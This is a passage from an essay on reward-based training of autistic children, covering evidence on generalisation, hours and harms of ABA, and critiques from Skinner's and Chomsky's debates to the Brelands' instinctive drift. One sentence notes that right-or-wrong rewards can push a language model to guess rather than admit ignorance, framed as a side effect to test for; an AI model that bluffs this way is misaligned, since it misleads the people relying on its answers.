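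According to *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention*, Lovaas reported in 1987 that 47% of the children who had intensive therapy reached the normal range on tests of cognitive ability and went to mainstream schools, compared with 2% of the children who did not. An ordinary classroom is very different from a therapy session, so this would be strong evidence of carry-over if it were reliable. However, Lovaas did not assign the children to groups at random, and *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* reports that other researchers have not replicated the finding.

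### Teaching during play and daily routines

Many therapists have since moved their teaching away from the table. In the Child Mind Institute's *The Controversy Around ABA*, the behaviour analyst Sara Germansky describes teaching colours with a red toy car and a yellow one. When a boy asks for a car, she asks which one he wants, so he has to say "the red car" and then show her which one is red.

The car can then be the reward, and the boy may also practise with different toys, in different rooms and with his parents. Stokes and Baer had recommended natural rewards and varied lessons. Germansky thinks children can use skills elsewhere more easily when they have learned them this way.

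The 2015 consensus paper gave such methods a shared name, naturalistic developmental behavioural interventions. They combine the principles of reward with research on how children usually develop. Therapists use everyday activities, natural rewards and the child's interests, and often focus on early social skills such as sharing attention to a toy with another person. Examples include the Early Start Denver Model and the play-based programme JASPER.

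Developmental therapies depend less on deliberate reward. Adults mostly follow the child's lead and try to build longer and more responsive exchanges, hoping that language and other skills will develop from them. These therapies are a useful comparison because, if skills learned in them also carried over poorly, the problem would be hard to attribute to rewards such as stickers and biscuits.

### Different meanings of "it worked"

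A study can find that a therapy worked without testing whether its effects carried over outside the lessons. Sandbank and colleagues therefore sorted outcomes in two ways. An outcome is proximal if it measures what the therapist directly taught, and distal if it measures broader development. It is context-bound if researchers measured it in conditions much like those of the lessons, and generalised if the conditions were different.

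For the cup lesson, the possibilities might look like this:

| | In or near the lesson (context-bound) | Elsewhere (generalised) |
|---|---|---|
| What the therapist taught (proximal) | Touches the cup when the therapist asks | Fetches a cup when a grandparent asks in the kitchen |
| Broader development (distal) | Starts using words with the therapist that nobody taught | Scores higher on a general language test given by a stranger |

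In their update, *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)*, Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2023) counted an outcome as generalised if the conditions of testing and teaching differed on at least two of four points: the materials, the place, the other person and the style of interaction.

Across all the studies, effects on generalised outcomes were 0.27 standard deviations smaller than effects on context-bound ones, and effects on distal outcomes were 0.15 smaller than effects on proximal ones. These differences are substantial because many of the average effects in the update are between 0.2 and 0.4. A parent who hears that a therapy is effective therefore has reason to ask where the researchers measured the effect and how closely the test matched the lessons.

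Some of the difference may come from the tests. Researchers often design their own measures to detect exactly what they taught, whereas a standard language test covers much more and may miss a small improvement. A better test of carry-over would measure the same skill inside and outside the lesson, as Stokes, Baer and Jackson did when they counted how often children greeted staff who had not trained them.

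The comparison also covers every kind of therapy in the review, including music therapy and computer-based therapies. It shows that teaching young autistic children generally has larger effects close to the lesson than further from it. It does not show that reward causes this gap, or that the gap is wider for discrete-trial teaching than for other methods.

### What controlled studies have found

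The original Project AIM combined data on 6,240 children under eight, in 130 groups. The update added studies up to November 2021 and covers 13,304 children in 252 studies, 173 of them randomised trials. Project AIM is especially useful because it shows how the results change as the standard of evidence rises.

The table gives some of the average effects from the 2023 update, in standard deviations.

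| Therapy and outcome | All randomised trials | Without parents' and teachers' reports | Assessors didn't know the child's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: challenging behaviour and social-emotional skills | 0.58 | No effect established | Too few studies |
| Developmental: social communication | 0.28 | 0.31 | Too few studies |
| Naturalistic: social communication | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.11 (not significant) |
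| Naturalistic: language | 0.16 | Not significant | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Naturalistic: diagnostic features of autism | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

"Behavioural" here means therapies that rely mainly on adult-led teaching and tangible rewards, including discrete-trial teaching. Their only significant effect in randomised trials was based largely on reports from parents and teachers who knew which children had received the therapy. These parents and teachers usually hope the therapy will work, and some report improvement even when researchers have provided no treatment. This is a problem for research on carry-over because parents also see the child at home, in shops and with relatives, where carry-over would show.

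Filming the child doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a therapist teaches a mother to wait longer for her son to speak, and researchers then count his words while the two play. He may say more to her because she gives him more time, but no more than before to anyone else. Someone counting the words would still record an improvement, even without knowing which group he was in. Sandbank and colleagues therefore treat the mother as one of the assessors and exclude such results from the strictest analysis if she knew about the therapy.

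Stricter standards also leave fewer studies, so a real effect can stop being statistically significant without getting smaller. This could explain some, but probably not all, of the changes in the table. The naturalistic therapies' effect on social communication fell from 0.36 to 0.11, while their effect on diagnostic features fell only from 0.44 to 0.30.

That last effect was the only significant one under the strictest standard. Sandbank and colleagues think it reflects better social communication, partly because these therapies seemed to have no effect on repetitive behaviour, but their own low estimate for social communication makes this less certain. They also warn that a diagnostic score covers neutral or useful traits, such as strong special interests, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a child is better off.

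### Why there is so little evidence on discrete trials

Few researchers have run the trials needed to test whether discrete-trial teaching carries over, so these results don't show that it doesn't. In the 2020 review, only 8 of the 27 studies of behavioural therapies were randomised. The update found more, but most of the new ones tested short programmes for particular problems rather than the intensive, wide-ranging therapy that Lovaas promoted.

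One small randomised trial of intensive therapy, published by Tristram Smith and colleagues in 2000, found gains on standard tests of thinking and language given by independent assessors. Nobody had replicated it by the time of the 2020 review. *Comprehensive ABA-based interventions in the treatment of children with autism spectrum disorder*, a meta-analysis from 2023, rated its evidence as very low quality. In most of the studies it included, parents chose which therapy their child received, and none of the studies reported an adequate method of randomising.

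The update also includes a direct comparison of intensive behavioural therapy with the Early Start Denver Model, in which neither produced better results. This is a reason to be cautious about the more favourable figures for naturalistic therapies. The two kinds of therapy differ in their rewards, their settings, what they teach and how much the child gets to choose, so even a clear advantage for one wouldn't show which difference was responsible.

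Studies of naturalistic and behavioural therapies also use different kinds of tests, which makes their average effects harder to compare. As of 2020, about 48% of the outcomes in studies of naturalistic therapies were proximal, meaning that they measured skills the therapy had directly taught, compared with about 14% in studies of behavioural therapies. Studies of behavioural therapies therefore measured broader changes more often, although they relied much more on parents and teachers to judge the results.

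Like Project AIM, the 2022 umbrella review *Efficacy of psychosocial interventions for Autism spectrum disorder* found that effects weaken under stricter standards. It examined 46 meta-analyses, of which 15 included at least two randomised trials with a low risk that the assessors' knowledge had biased the results. When the reviewers counted only those trials, only four of the 15 still had even weak support for an effect.

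Many behaviour analysts object that such reviews exclude most of their evidence. They often use single-case studies, which measure one child repeatedly to see whether behaviour changes when the teaching changes. Samuel Odom, who co-directed a major American review of autism practices, argues in The Transmitter's *Why autism therapies have an evidence problem* that excluding these studies leaves out important information. His review identified 28 practices as evidence-based, and 85% of its studies were single-case. Micheal Sandbank replies in the same article that such designs can detect changes in specific skills but are not suited to tracking long-term development.

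Both positions seem reasonable to me. A single-case study can show convincingly that reward taught a child to ask for a drink, and it can show whether the child also asks at home, if the researcher checks. It is much less useful for finding out whether two years of therapy improved a child's language more than two years of growing up without it would have.

There is also some evidence that gains in skills close to those taught can lead to broader ones. The 2020 review singled out a British trial of a developmental therapy that made parents' exchanges with their children more responsive. The therapy was linked to improvement on standard tests by independent assessors, and the improvement lasted after the therapy stopped. However, this therapy did not depend on tangible rewards.

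In the newest overview, *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth*, Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues (2026) find that average effects are generally small to medium and that bias may have inflated them. They also cite a review of therapies for children under two, which found that parents' ways of interacting improved more consistently than the children's skills did.

### Whether repetition makes learning too narrow

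Discrete-trial teaching is very repetitive, and the repetition itself might make it harder for autistic people to carry a skill over outside the lesson. A 2015 vision experiment by Hila Harris and colleagues seemed to support this idea. They trained autistic and non-autistic adults to spot a small patch of lines tilted differently from those around it. The patch appeared briefly, and then another pattern covered it. The researchers measured each person's threshold, the shortest delay between the patch and the second pattern at which the person could still do the task well enough.

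The patch stayed in one place for several days of training and then moved to another. Non-autistic adults had to relearn the task there but did so faster than the first time. Autistic adults showed negative transfer, doing worse in the second place than they had in the first.

Harris, Israeli and colleagues (2016), in *Response*, score this effect by subtracting the average threshold at the first location from the average at the second, so someone who averaged 150 milliseconds at the first and 170 at the second would score +20. A negative score means the first training helped. When the researchers mixed in trials without the target, both groups had negative scores on average, so the problem disappeared.

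Harris and colleagues thought that repeated exposure to the same target had weakened the visual system's response to it, and that the extra trials prevented this. They suggested that repetition might cause similar problems in other kinds of learning, including therapy.

Mercado, Church and Seccia (2016), in *Perceptual learning in autism*, proposed that the difficulty of the task might explain the results instead. The autistic adults found the task harder, even though the researchers had already made it easier for them. The extra trials improved their performance from the start, and the groups that started at a similar level learned and generalised to a similar extent. Mercado and colleagues also pointed out that both kinds of training showed the target equally often, so the number of repetitions couldn't explain why one worked better. Long unbroken runs of the target might still matter,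 but that is a narrower claim than that repetition does harm.

Harris and colleagues replied that if difficulty were to blame, people with the highest initial thresholds should have had the most trouble at the second location. In the autistic group with standard training, the correlation between a person's first-day threshold and their score was 0.03. In the other three groups it ranged from −0.58 to −0.73, so people who had found the task harder at first tended to benefit more from their earlier training.

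The negative correlations are a problem for the simplest version of Mercado and colleagues' explanation. The correlation of 0.03 is much weaker evidence, because the reported p-values imply only about nine or ten people per group. With nine people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.65 to +0.68. Difficulty could still have contributed to the difference between the groups. A larger experiment that matched the groups on difficulty would test this better.

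Harris and colleagues also noted that, in their earlier work, the extra trials helped only when the background lines were at a particular angle to the target. A general need for variety or rest wouldn't explain that. The effect seems to depend on how the visual system handles lines, so there is less reason to expect it in a lesson on greeting people.

The experiment tested repetition only in adults. It did not test therapy or compare rewarded practice with unrewarded practice. Mercado and colleagues cite other studies in which autistic people learning categories and sequences generalised about as well as other people after extended training. They conclude that no single rule about avoiding repetition is likely to suit everyone.

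### How many hours of therapy

American clinicians commonly recommend 20 to 40 hours of intensive behavioural therapy a week, though Germansky says most children receive 10 or 20. The case for long hours depends on the belief that broad, lasting gains require them. The extra hours are much harder to justify if they mainly improve performance in the lesson.

The evidence is mixed on whether more therapy leads to greater improvement. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021) cites several meta-analyses in which children who had more hours of ABA at an early age improved more. But the Project AIM team examined 144 studies with 9,038 children and found that, within any type of therapy, the size of the effect was not linked to hours per day, total duration or total hours. Penner and colleagues report this result alongside another recent meta-analysis in which intensity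 and duration did make a difference.

Comparing results between studies that gave different hours of therapy can mislead, because clinicians may give more hours to children who need more help, and well-funded programmes may offer more hours and better therapists. Assigning the hours at random avoids this problem. The trial that compared behavioural therapy with the Early Start Denver Model also varied the intensity, and more intensive therapy did not produce better results. One trial can't rule out that more hours benefit some children, but it gives little support to a standard recommendation of 40 hours.

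### How often researchers look for harm

Long hours of therapy may do harm as well as good, but most studies don't provide evidence about the harms. In the 2023 update, only 10% of the research reports mentioned adverse events, meaning anything bad that happened during or after the therapy, whatever its cause. About a third of these recorded at least one such event. Examples included intense aggression in a child and serious effects on a parent's mental health.

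Researchers who looked more carefully for adverse events seem to have found them more often. Of the reports that mentioned adverse events but described no monitoring for them, 76% said there had been none, compared with 50% of those that described at least some monitoring. These percentages come from only about 29 reports, so the difference is uncertain, but we would expect it if many problems go unnoticed.

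None of the 289 reports mentioned harm, meaning lasting deterioration, or any plan to watch for it after the therapy ended. This gap affects every type of therapy in the review, not just those that use rewards. Leaf and colleagues defend long hours by observing that no data link any number of hours of ABA to harmful results. This defense is weak because, given the gap in reporting, there would probably be little such data even if the harm were common.

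### Autistic people's reports of harm

Many autistic people have described physical or emotional harm from ABA, according to The Transmitter. Some of their criticism concerns punishment, and some concerns the therapy's aims, which could do harm even if the therapist is kind and uses only rewards.

Ari Ne'eman, a co-founder of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, objects to training children to make eye contact, sit still or stop flapping their hands so that they look more like other children. He argues that it can be actively harmful to teach children from an early age that the way they move is wrong. He also thinks therapists may suppress behaviour that a child is using to try to communicate, and that therapy can leave children "more controllable but worse off than they were before". He doesn't object to structured early help itself, and he regards self-injury as a serious problem.

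Carry-over outside the lesson is good only if the behaviour is worth keeping. A child rewarded for sitting still gets the reward regardless of how much effort it takes, or whether they had been moving to relieve distress. Autistic people often use the word "masking" for hiding their natural behaviour to fit in. If a child learns to mask everywhere, a therapist would record excellent generalisation, while the child might find it a constant strain.

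Leaf and colleagues, who include behaviour analysts, parents and autistic people, answer several of the criticisms. Two of them worked with Lovaas for many years, so they know the early programme well but are not neutral about it. They accept that Lovaas used electric shock in the 1960s and that his later programme used spanking until the late 1970s, but argue that today's therapists rarely use such methods, with exceptions such as the Judge Rotenberg Center in Massachusetts. They also say that good therapy was never rigid, that 40 hours was an average, not a rule, and that therapists should set the hours for each child and keep checking whether the child is happy.

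They are right that the use of shock in the 1960s doesn't tell us what happens in an ordinary clinic now, but they are mistaken that Lovaas used it only for life-threatening self-injury. A study he published with two colleagues in 1965 used painful shocks on five-year-old twins to reduce tantrums and repetitive movements, and to get the boys to approach adults.

Their answer on masking is also unconvincing. They argue that the outcomes of intensive therapy come from objective, standard measures, such as intelligence tests and school placement, so it is hard to argue that children are only masking. These measures can show that a child has learned a lot, and masking couldn't easily produce a large gain on an intelligence test. But they don't measure strain or anxiety. A child who masks well may do well at school, so a good placement doesn't rule out masking.

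Personal accounts are good evidence that some people suffered, and they can help researchers identify harms that nobody has measured. We can't use them to estimate how common those harms are, because people with very bad or very good experiences may be more likely to speak up, and it is hard to separate the effects of today's methods from those of older ones. Existing trials don't resolve these uncertainties, so we can't yet conclude that modern ABA is generally safe or that it usually does harm.

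Better trials could settle much of this. Researchers could test skills with people and in places not involved in the teaching, assign hours of therapy at random, and record distress during lessons as carefully as correct answers. Trials alone can't settle whether a child ought to learn to make eye contact, because that also depends on what people value.

Some of these values can still guide what researchers measure. According to Sandbank and colleagues, one question in Australia's national guideline is whether the child will view the support positively later in life. Researchers could find out by following children from randomised trials into adulthood and asking them.

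## Whether a training method needs a complete theory of behaviour to justify it

Researchers who study therapy for autistic children rarely look for lasting harm, so trials can't yet show which side effects a therapist can safely ignore. A comprehensiveness claim might offer a different kind of reassurance. Written out in full, the comprehensiveness argument runs:

1. The theory covers all behaviour.
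2. So whatever the training changes is something the theory describes.
3. So a trainer who follows the theory misses nothing important.
4. So the training is justified.

Defenders of reward-based training seldom set out all four steps together, but Skinner came close. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that theory is "particularly helpful in justifying practice" because behaviour modification often means a vast change in how we deal with people. Skinner explained what people do by their genetic and individual history, rather than by the feelings and states of mind used in traditional explanations.

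Suppose a father worries that gold stars for reading will spoil his daughter's love of books. For Skinner, "love of books" describes how the girl behaves around books and what keeps her doing so, not a separate cause inside her that makes her read. A teacher who accepts this, and whose records show the girl reading as much as ever, may feel that she has answered the father.

Skinner also made a broader claim that could serve as a justification. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who quotes the claim to attack it in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971), Skinner held that the environment exerts all control over behaviour, so leaving people to decide for themselves only replaces one kind of control with another. If so, the gold stars take away no freedom that the girl ever had. But this wouldn't make every kind of control equally good. A child can play her friends, parents and books off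 against one another, which is much harder with a therapist who decides when she gets a drink.

### What would follow if the theory were complete

Even a complete theory of behaviour would leave gaps in the argument for a training method. Training might change how anxious a child feels, for example, which doesn't sound like behaviour. Skinner could answer that private events such as thoughts and feelings are behaviour too. The theory would then cover anxiety, but the trainer's records would not, because they include only what an observer can see.

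Even a complete theory of behaviour wouldn't ensure that a trainer notices every effect of training. A chess player who knows the rules, which cover every possible game, can still overlook what a move will lead to. Similarly, a theory can explain why a trained greeting didn't carry over to other situations only after someone notices that it didn't. A trainer also never knows a learner's whole history, which, by Skinner's own account, affects what the training will do.

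Knowing every effect of the training still wouldn't justify it, because some of the effects might be bad. Behaviour analysts in the 1970s disagreed about whether a treatment was justified, and their shared theory could do little to settle the dispute. In 1974 George Rekers and Ivar Lovaas published a treatment meant to make a young boy, whom they called Kirk, behave in a more conventionally masculine way. *The weight of harm* recounts the objections that colleagues soon raised. One group of critics included Donald Baer, who had co-written the founding paper of applied behaviour analysis in 1968. In that paper, he and his co-authors told researchers to choose behaviours for their importance to people and society "rather than their importance to theory", and to ask how much a change matters to the person concerned.

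The critics thought Kirk's treatment failed this test. Rekers replied that the treatment would be justified even if Kirk could have grown up gay and contented. Both sides could agree about how rewards change behaviour and still disagree about what Kirk should become.

A trainer can use even an incomplete theory to predict where side effects are likely and test for them. Trained skills can fade after rewards stop, which is called extinction, so there is reason to test them again some months later. Children may greet only the adult who trained them, so there is reason to test greetings with strangers. A reward that scores answers only as right or wrong can favour guessing, so there is reason to check whether a language model still admits ignorance. If the theory used this way is incomplete or wrong, the worst result is a wasted test or a missed effect that someone else may still find. Claiming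 that the theory is complete gives trainers a reason to skip tests it doesn't call for, so if the claim is wrong, harm may go unnoticed.

### ABA as a science that trials can't judge

Mickey Keenan, a behaviour analyst at Ulster University, defends ABA with the related argument that it is the application of a science and not one product among others. In 2009 Northern Ireland's education minister called ABA one of many commercially available interventions for autistic children. Keenan calls this "a classic category mistake" in *Evidence and Policy*, a presentation to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Practitioners use the science to tailor teaching to each child, and he describes the result as "science without groups". He compares refusing to use it for lack of randomised trials to refusing to use a parachute for the same reason. He and Karola Dillenburger had argued in 2011 that such trials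 are not a suitable way to judge any scientific discipline.

Nobody can run a trial of a whole discipline such as chemistry, but researchers do run trials of the drugs that chemists design, and they look for side effects however good the chemistry is. A programme of 30 hours a week for a three-year-old is more like a drug than a discipline. Parachutes are a poor comparison for therapy because a child's language usually develops somewhat even without therapy. Almost everyone who jumps from an aeroplane without a parachute dies within minutes, so nobody needs a control group to show that parachutes work.

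Keenan's presentation isn't consistent on this point. It cites with approval a 2012 decision by an American benefits panel that there was enough evidence to classify ABA as a medical therapy. If ABA is a therapy for insurance purposes, it is also a therapy when researchers ask whether it works. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, by practitioners more receptive to the critics, also rejects the idea of ABA as a treatment that aims to cure autism. That is a sensible view of its aims, but it doesn't reduce the need to test particular programmes.

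Keenan quotes a 2002 government task group as reporting that local professionals feared such an intense programme might cause psychological damage. He answers that no research supports this fear, but hardly any researchers had looked for lasting damage. His complaint that official panels left out people trained in ABA is more persuasive. Such a panel should include behaviour analysts and people who would think of effects that behaviour analysts don't usually measure.

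### Rewarded animals that drifted into instinct

Keller and Marian Breland tested the theory in practice on an unusually wide range of animals. They had worked with Skinner before starting a company that trained animals for shows, advertisements and shop displays. Their first report, in 1951, was optimistic. By their second, *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. They still said that the techniques worked in a wide range of cases, but they also described a pattern of failures that nothing in their own training had prepared them for.

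In one display, a pig had to carry large wooden coins several feet and drop them into a piggy bank, usually earning food after four or five coins. Pigs learned this quickly and at first ran eagerly back and forth. After some weeks or months, one pig after another began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. A pig might eventually take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and so fail to earn enough food in a day, and making the pigs hungrier didn't help.

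The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a display. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but was reluctant to let go of it. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behaviour got worse even though it earned no reward, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

Chickens had similar difficulties. About a fifth of those that had to peck plastic capsules down a slide began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Others learned to swing a toy bat by pulling a loop. When the trainers removed the cage, these chickens chased the ball all over the playing field, though they had never been able to reach it before. In another exhibit, chickens had only to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds, but more than half of them scratched at it vigorously. The Brelands added music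 and presented a "dancing chicken", which might make 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day.

The Brelands called the pattern "instinctive drift". Pigs root for food in the ground, raccoons rub and wash theirs, and chickens scratch for seeds and break open pods. They thought these instincts had overpowered the trained behaviour. They blamed three of behaviourists' unstated assumptions: that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that species differences hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response to any stimulus about equally well.

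The paper describes selected cases from a business, without control groups and mostly without counts, so it can't show how common the drift was. It is still strong evidence against the comprehensiveness argument, because the failures affected the behaviour that earned the food. The Brelands knew the theory well and had expected no trouble with the raccoon. If the theory couldn't predict how the rewarded response would change, it was a poor basis for predicting effects on other behaviour. The problem with the pigs also took weeks or months to appear, so a short test would have missed it.

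According to CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, many behaviour analysts thought the Brelands were abandoning the field, and Skinner at first agreed. He could reasonably have replied that his theory included genetic history. But listing genes among the causes of behaviour doesn't let a trainer predict that pigs will root at coins. The Brelands concluded that a trainer also has to know the species' instincts, evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

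### A behaviour analyst's doubts about reinforcement

Later researchers revised the theory of learning to account for the misbehaving animals. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the drift looked more like Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal for food comes to produce some of the behaviour that food produces. If a coin regularly comes before food, a pig may start to treat the coin as food.

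In *Rethinking Reinforcement* (2012), the behaviour analyst William Baum called the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". He was criticising the idea, which Skinner had taken over from Thorndike, that a reward strengthens whatever response comes just before it. He pointed out that if a pizza arrives while you are watching television, you don't become keener on television.

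Baum's laboratory evidence came from John Staddon's work with animals that got food at regular intervals whatever they did. A pigeon fed every 12 seconds went to the window of its chamber and flapped its wings early in each interval, but stopped before the food came. A rat fed every 30 seconds drank and ran early in the interval, and also stopped before the food came. Food didn't arrive just after these activities, so it can't have strengthened them that way. Baum thinks that food instead brings out a range of food-related activities. Pressing a lever becomes one of them when it leads to food, and rooting at coins became one for the pigs.

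Baum's theory is a good example of the modest use. He treats behaviour as a division of time, so more time on one activity means less on others. A student who spends 16 waking hours on classes, study, meals, leisure and a job can't add two hours of study without losing two hours of something else, such as sleep. Anyone who accepts this should expect rewarded training to reduce some other activity and should find out which. In Baum's example, a teacher gives a child attention for working, and the child works more and spends less time hitting and yelling. But the child could equally have spent less time helping a classmate, and which activity is reduced can't be predicted from the theory alone.

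Baum also concedes that experiments can refute a particular theory within his framework or its older rival, but not either framework itself, because its supporters can always devise another theory. People choose between frameworks for their plausibility and elegance. That may be a good way to organise a science, but a framework that can accommodate any result can accommodate a child's behaviour even when the trainer has overlooked something.

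### Whether the terms keep their meaning outside the laboratory

Chomsky had made a similar point in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), which criticised Skinner's attempt to explain language with concepts from animal experiments. Chomsky accepted that these concepts are clear enough in the laboratory, where an experimenter can identify the light, the press of the bar and the food pellet separately, then find out how they are related.

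When someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributed the response to subtle properties of the painting. But the person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low, or reminded them of a camping trip, and Skinner would then have had to name some other property as the stimulus. He could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so he couldn't use it to predict the response.

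Chomsky also criticized Skinner's use of "reinforcement". Skinner wrote that authors may gain reinforcement from readers centuries later, and that people can find it reinforcing to imagine things that never happen. A food pellet affects a rat because the rat gets it, but an author never meets those readers. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way to say that X wants or likes Y. Skinner's claims were therefore false or covered very little of language if his terms kept their laboratory meanings, and no more scientific than everyday talk if he used the terms more loosely.

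The same problem affects the father's question about gold stars. If the teacher uses "reinforcer" strictly, she can test whether stars make the girl read more, but she has no established law about how they affect the girl's curiosity. If she uses the word for anything the girl finds worthwhile, her theory covers curiosity too but no longer predicts how the stars will affect it.

Chomsky also cited evidence that animals can learn without a reward. Once there was food in a maze, rats that had already explored it without food made far fewer mistakes than rats that hadn't explored it. Some theorists replied that exploring had satisfied a drive to explore. That could be true, but a theorist who adds a new drive whenever an animal learns without food can explain any result afterwards.

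Skinner never wrote a full reply to Chomsky's review. In a lecture printed in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled that he read about six pages of the typescript, decided that Chomsky had missed the point, and stopped. Kenneth MacCorquodale answered for him in 1970. *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Palmer, 2006) reports that MacCorquodale agreed that the book was an untested hypothesis but denied that this made it wrong. He thought it strange to suppose that nature has different laws for laboratories and for everywhere else, so he argued that we should assume the principles apply generally until they fail. He added that Chomsky had ignored a central theme of the book, that many causes act on speech at once.

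Chomsky replied in a footnote that he had set out to show that Skinner's claims were either plainly false or empty, not to disprove them with data. He said MacCorquodale had defended the claims by interpreting them in ways that made them empty.

David Palmer, a behaviour analyst who admires Skinner's book, defends it as interpretation. Scientists test principles under controlled conditions, then use them to make sense of events that nobody can control, as astronomers do with the laws of motion. Palmer also shows that Skinner meant his terms literally. Chomsky had written that when Skinner called a hobby reinforcing, he surely didn't mean that it made the behaviour leading to it more likely, but Skinner noted that he meant exactly that. Palmer says apparent exceptions often come from overlooking other causes. For instance, laughter rewards a joke, but people don't usually retell it straight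 away because the audience has already heard it.

Palmer's defence works well against the charge that applying laboratory principles to ordinary life is inherently unscientific. A behaviour analyst can also avoid circularity by finding out what works as a reward in one task and predicting that it will work in another. But astronomers earned their confidence by predicting eclipses and the return of comets, and explaining why someone didn't repeat a joke is much easier. Palmer says scientists will only ever study a small part of nature under controlled conditions, and he describes the dispute as a bet on whether human language works by the same principles as animal behaviour.

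MacCorquodale's rule of assuming that principles are general until they fail is reasonable in research, where a mistaken assumption wastes some of the researcher's time. When the same rule guides the training of children, the child bears the consequences if a principle turns out not to apply to them.

There may also be no neutral way to choose between Skinner's theory and Chomsky's. Lacey (1980) argued in *Psychological Conflict And Human Nature* that a reasonable choice between them depends on a conception of human nature and involves value judgements. If so, a therapist who cites Skinner's theory to parents with a different conception is partly assuming what she needs to show.

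### Settings that make the theory true

Supporters of reward-based training can point out that it often works, in factories and schools as well as laboratories. Barry Schwartz and Hugh Lacey developed an unusual answer, which they first applied to factory work in *Operant Psychology As Factory Psychology* (1978), written with Richard Schuldenfrei. The three argue that behaviour in modern factories follows Skinner's principles, but that work before industrial capitalism did not. They think the fit is so close partly because managers redesigned work along the same lines, through scientific management.

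A weaver who works at home may choose her own hours and methods, and work from habit, pride and duty to her family as well as for money. A small change in the price of cloth may not affect how she works. If she moves to a factory, she repeats one operation for a payment per piece, under a supervisor who sets the pace. Pay is now almost her only reason to work and speed is almost the only thing she can vary, so her output follows the pay closely. A psychologist who visits the factory will find that reward controls work, as it controls the pecking of a hungry pigeon in a box with one key. That finding is correct for work arranged this way, but it doesn't show that reward controls work in general.

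Schwartz and Lacey set out their wider case in a 1982 book, *Behaviorism, Science And Human Nature*, and returned to the evidence from applied work in a 1988 chapter, *What Applied Studies Of Human Operant Conditioning Tell Us*. They argue that success in a classroom or clinic shows that the principles of operant conditioning hold where someone controls the rewards and limits what else people can do, but not that these principles explain what the same people do elsewhere.

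This argument implies that a side effect of reward can look like evidence for the theory that justified using it. Suppose a school pays children to read, and after a year they read only when paid. An observer who arrives then will see that reading depends on reward, as the theory predicts, but not that the payments removed the children's other reasons to read. Schwartz and colleagues suggested that the overjustification effect might be a small laboratory version of what had happened to work. The only way to guard against this mistake is to record, before the payments begin, why the children read.

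The historical part of the argument is hard to test. A behaviour analyst could say that approval and family meals rewarded the home weaver too, only less visibly than wages. Unless someone can identify those rewards independently, this reply is open to Chomsky's objection. Researchers could test the rest of the argument, which implies that the principles should fit less well as people gain more alternatives and more reasons to act. Even if Schwartz and Lacey are right, a teacher can use the principles in a classroom where they hold, but success there doesn't prove that the principles cover the whole of a child's life.

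Steven Hayes, who later worked on the failed replication of Schwartz's rule-discovery result, reviewed the 1982 book unfavourably. He complained that it attacked a kind of behaviourist no living behaviourist would recognise, made the theory look ridiculous, and blurred the difference between behaviour theory as a science and behaviourism as a worldview. Schwartz and Lacey (1984), in *Behaviorism*, replied that behaviourism is not empty and that many of its claims are true, at least under some circumstances. The reply's subtitle, *Limited But Exacting, Or Comprehensive But Empty*, states the choice they thought behaviourists faced, between a theory that makes precise claims about restricted settings and one that applies to everything but has very little content.

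Hayes's distinction between the science and the worldview is good, but it doesn't rescue the comprehensiveness argument. If the two are separate, experiments that support the science can't be used as evidence that the theory covers all behaviour, because that claim belongs to the worldview.

### Justification without a complete theory

A training method could also be justified the way many drugs have been. Doctors used these drugs before anyone knew how they worked, but still had to show that they helped, look for side effects and get the patient's consent. A trainer could meet the same three requirements whatever theory of behaviour turns out to be right. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) similarly argues that any service for autistic people can have unethical components, and proposes one ethical framework for all of them, from ABA and developmental therapies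 to psychiatric medication.

Showing that a training method works is only part of justifying it. In *Reflections on science and technoscience*, Lacey separates the efficacy of a technology from its legitimacy. He argues that knowing why a technology works is never enough to show what kind of thing it is, including what it does to people and to social and economic systems, and that we can judge its legitimacy only by considering all of that. He was writing about technology in general, but the distinction suits a therapy that changes how a child spends most of the week.

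Wilkenfeld and McCarthy (2020), in *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum "Disorder"*, make the same separation for ABA. They assume for the sake of argument that intensive programmes of the kind Lovaas developed achieve their behavioural targets, but still object, mainly because the programmes interfere with children's autonomy. They add that 25 to 40 hours of therapy a week leaves a child less time for free play or hearing stories. They make an exception for immediate dangers, such as when a child keeps eating things that aren't food.

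They answer the defence that ABA works by considering whether the therapy changes a child deeply. If it does, they argue, it has replaced the child with someone more acceptable to others, which is not the same as helping the child. If it doesn't, the child has only learned to act differently, and there is too little evidence that this makes an autistic child's life better. They cite research linking autistic people's efforts to appear normal with suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

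The first half of this reply goes too far. Learning to read changes a child deeply, but nobody thinks it replaces the child. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy admit that teaching basic skills such as speech is the most compelling use of ABA. They worry that it may cover up whatever held the child back, but that doesn't seem a strong enough reason to withhold it. The second half is much better, because it is fair to demand evidence about the child's wellbeing and not just the behaviour, and a therapist can't meet that demand by showing that the child now sits still. Their evidence of harm is weak in places, as they acknowledge. One survey found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among people who had received ABA, but it relied on self-reports from a non-random sample.

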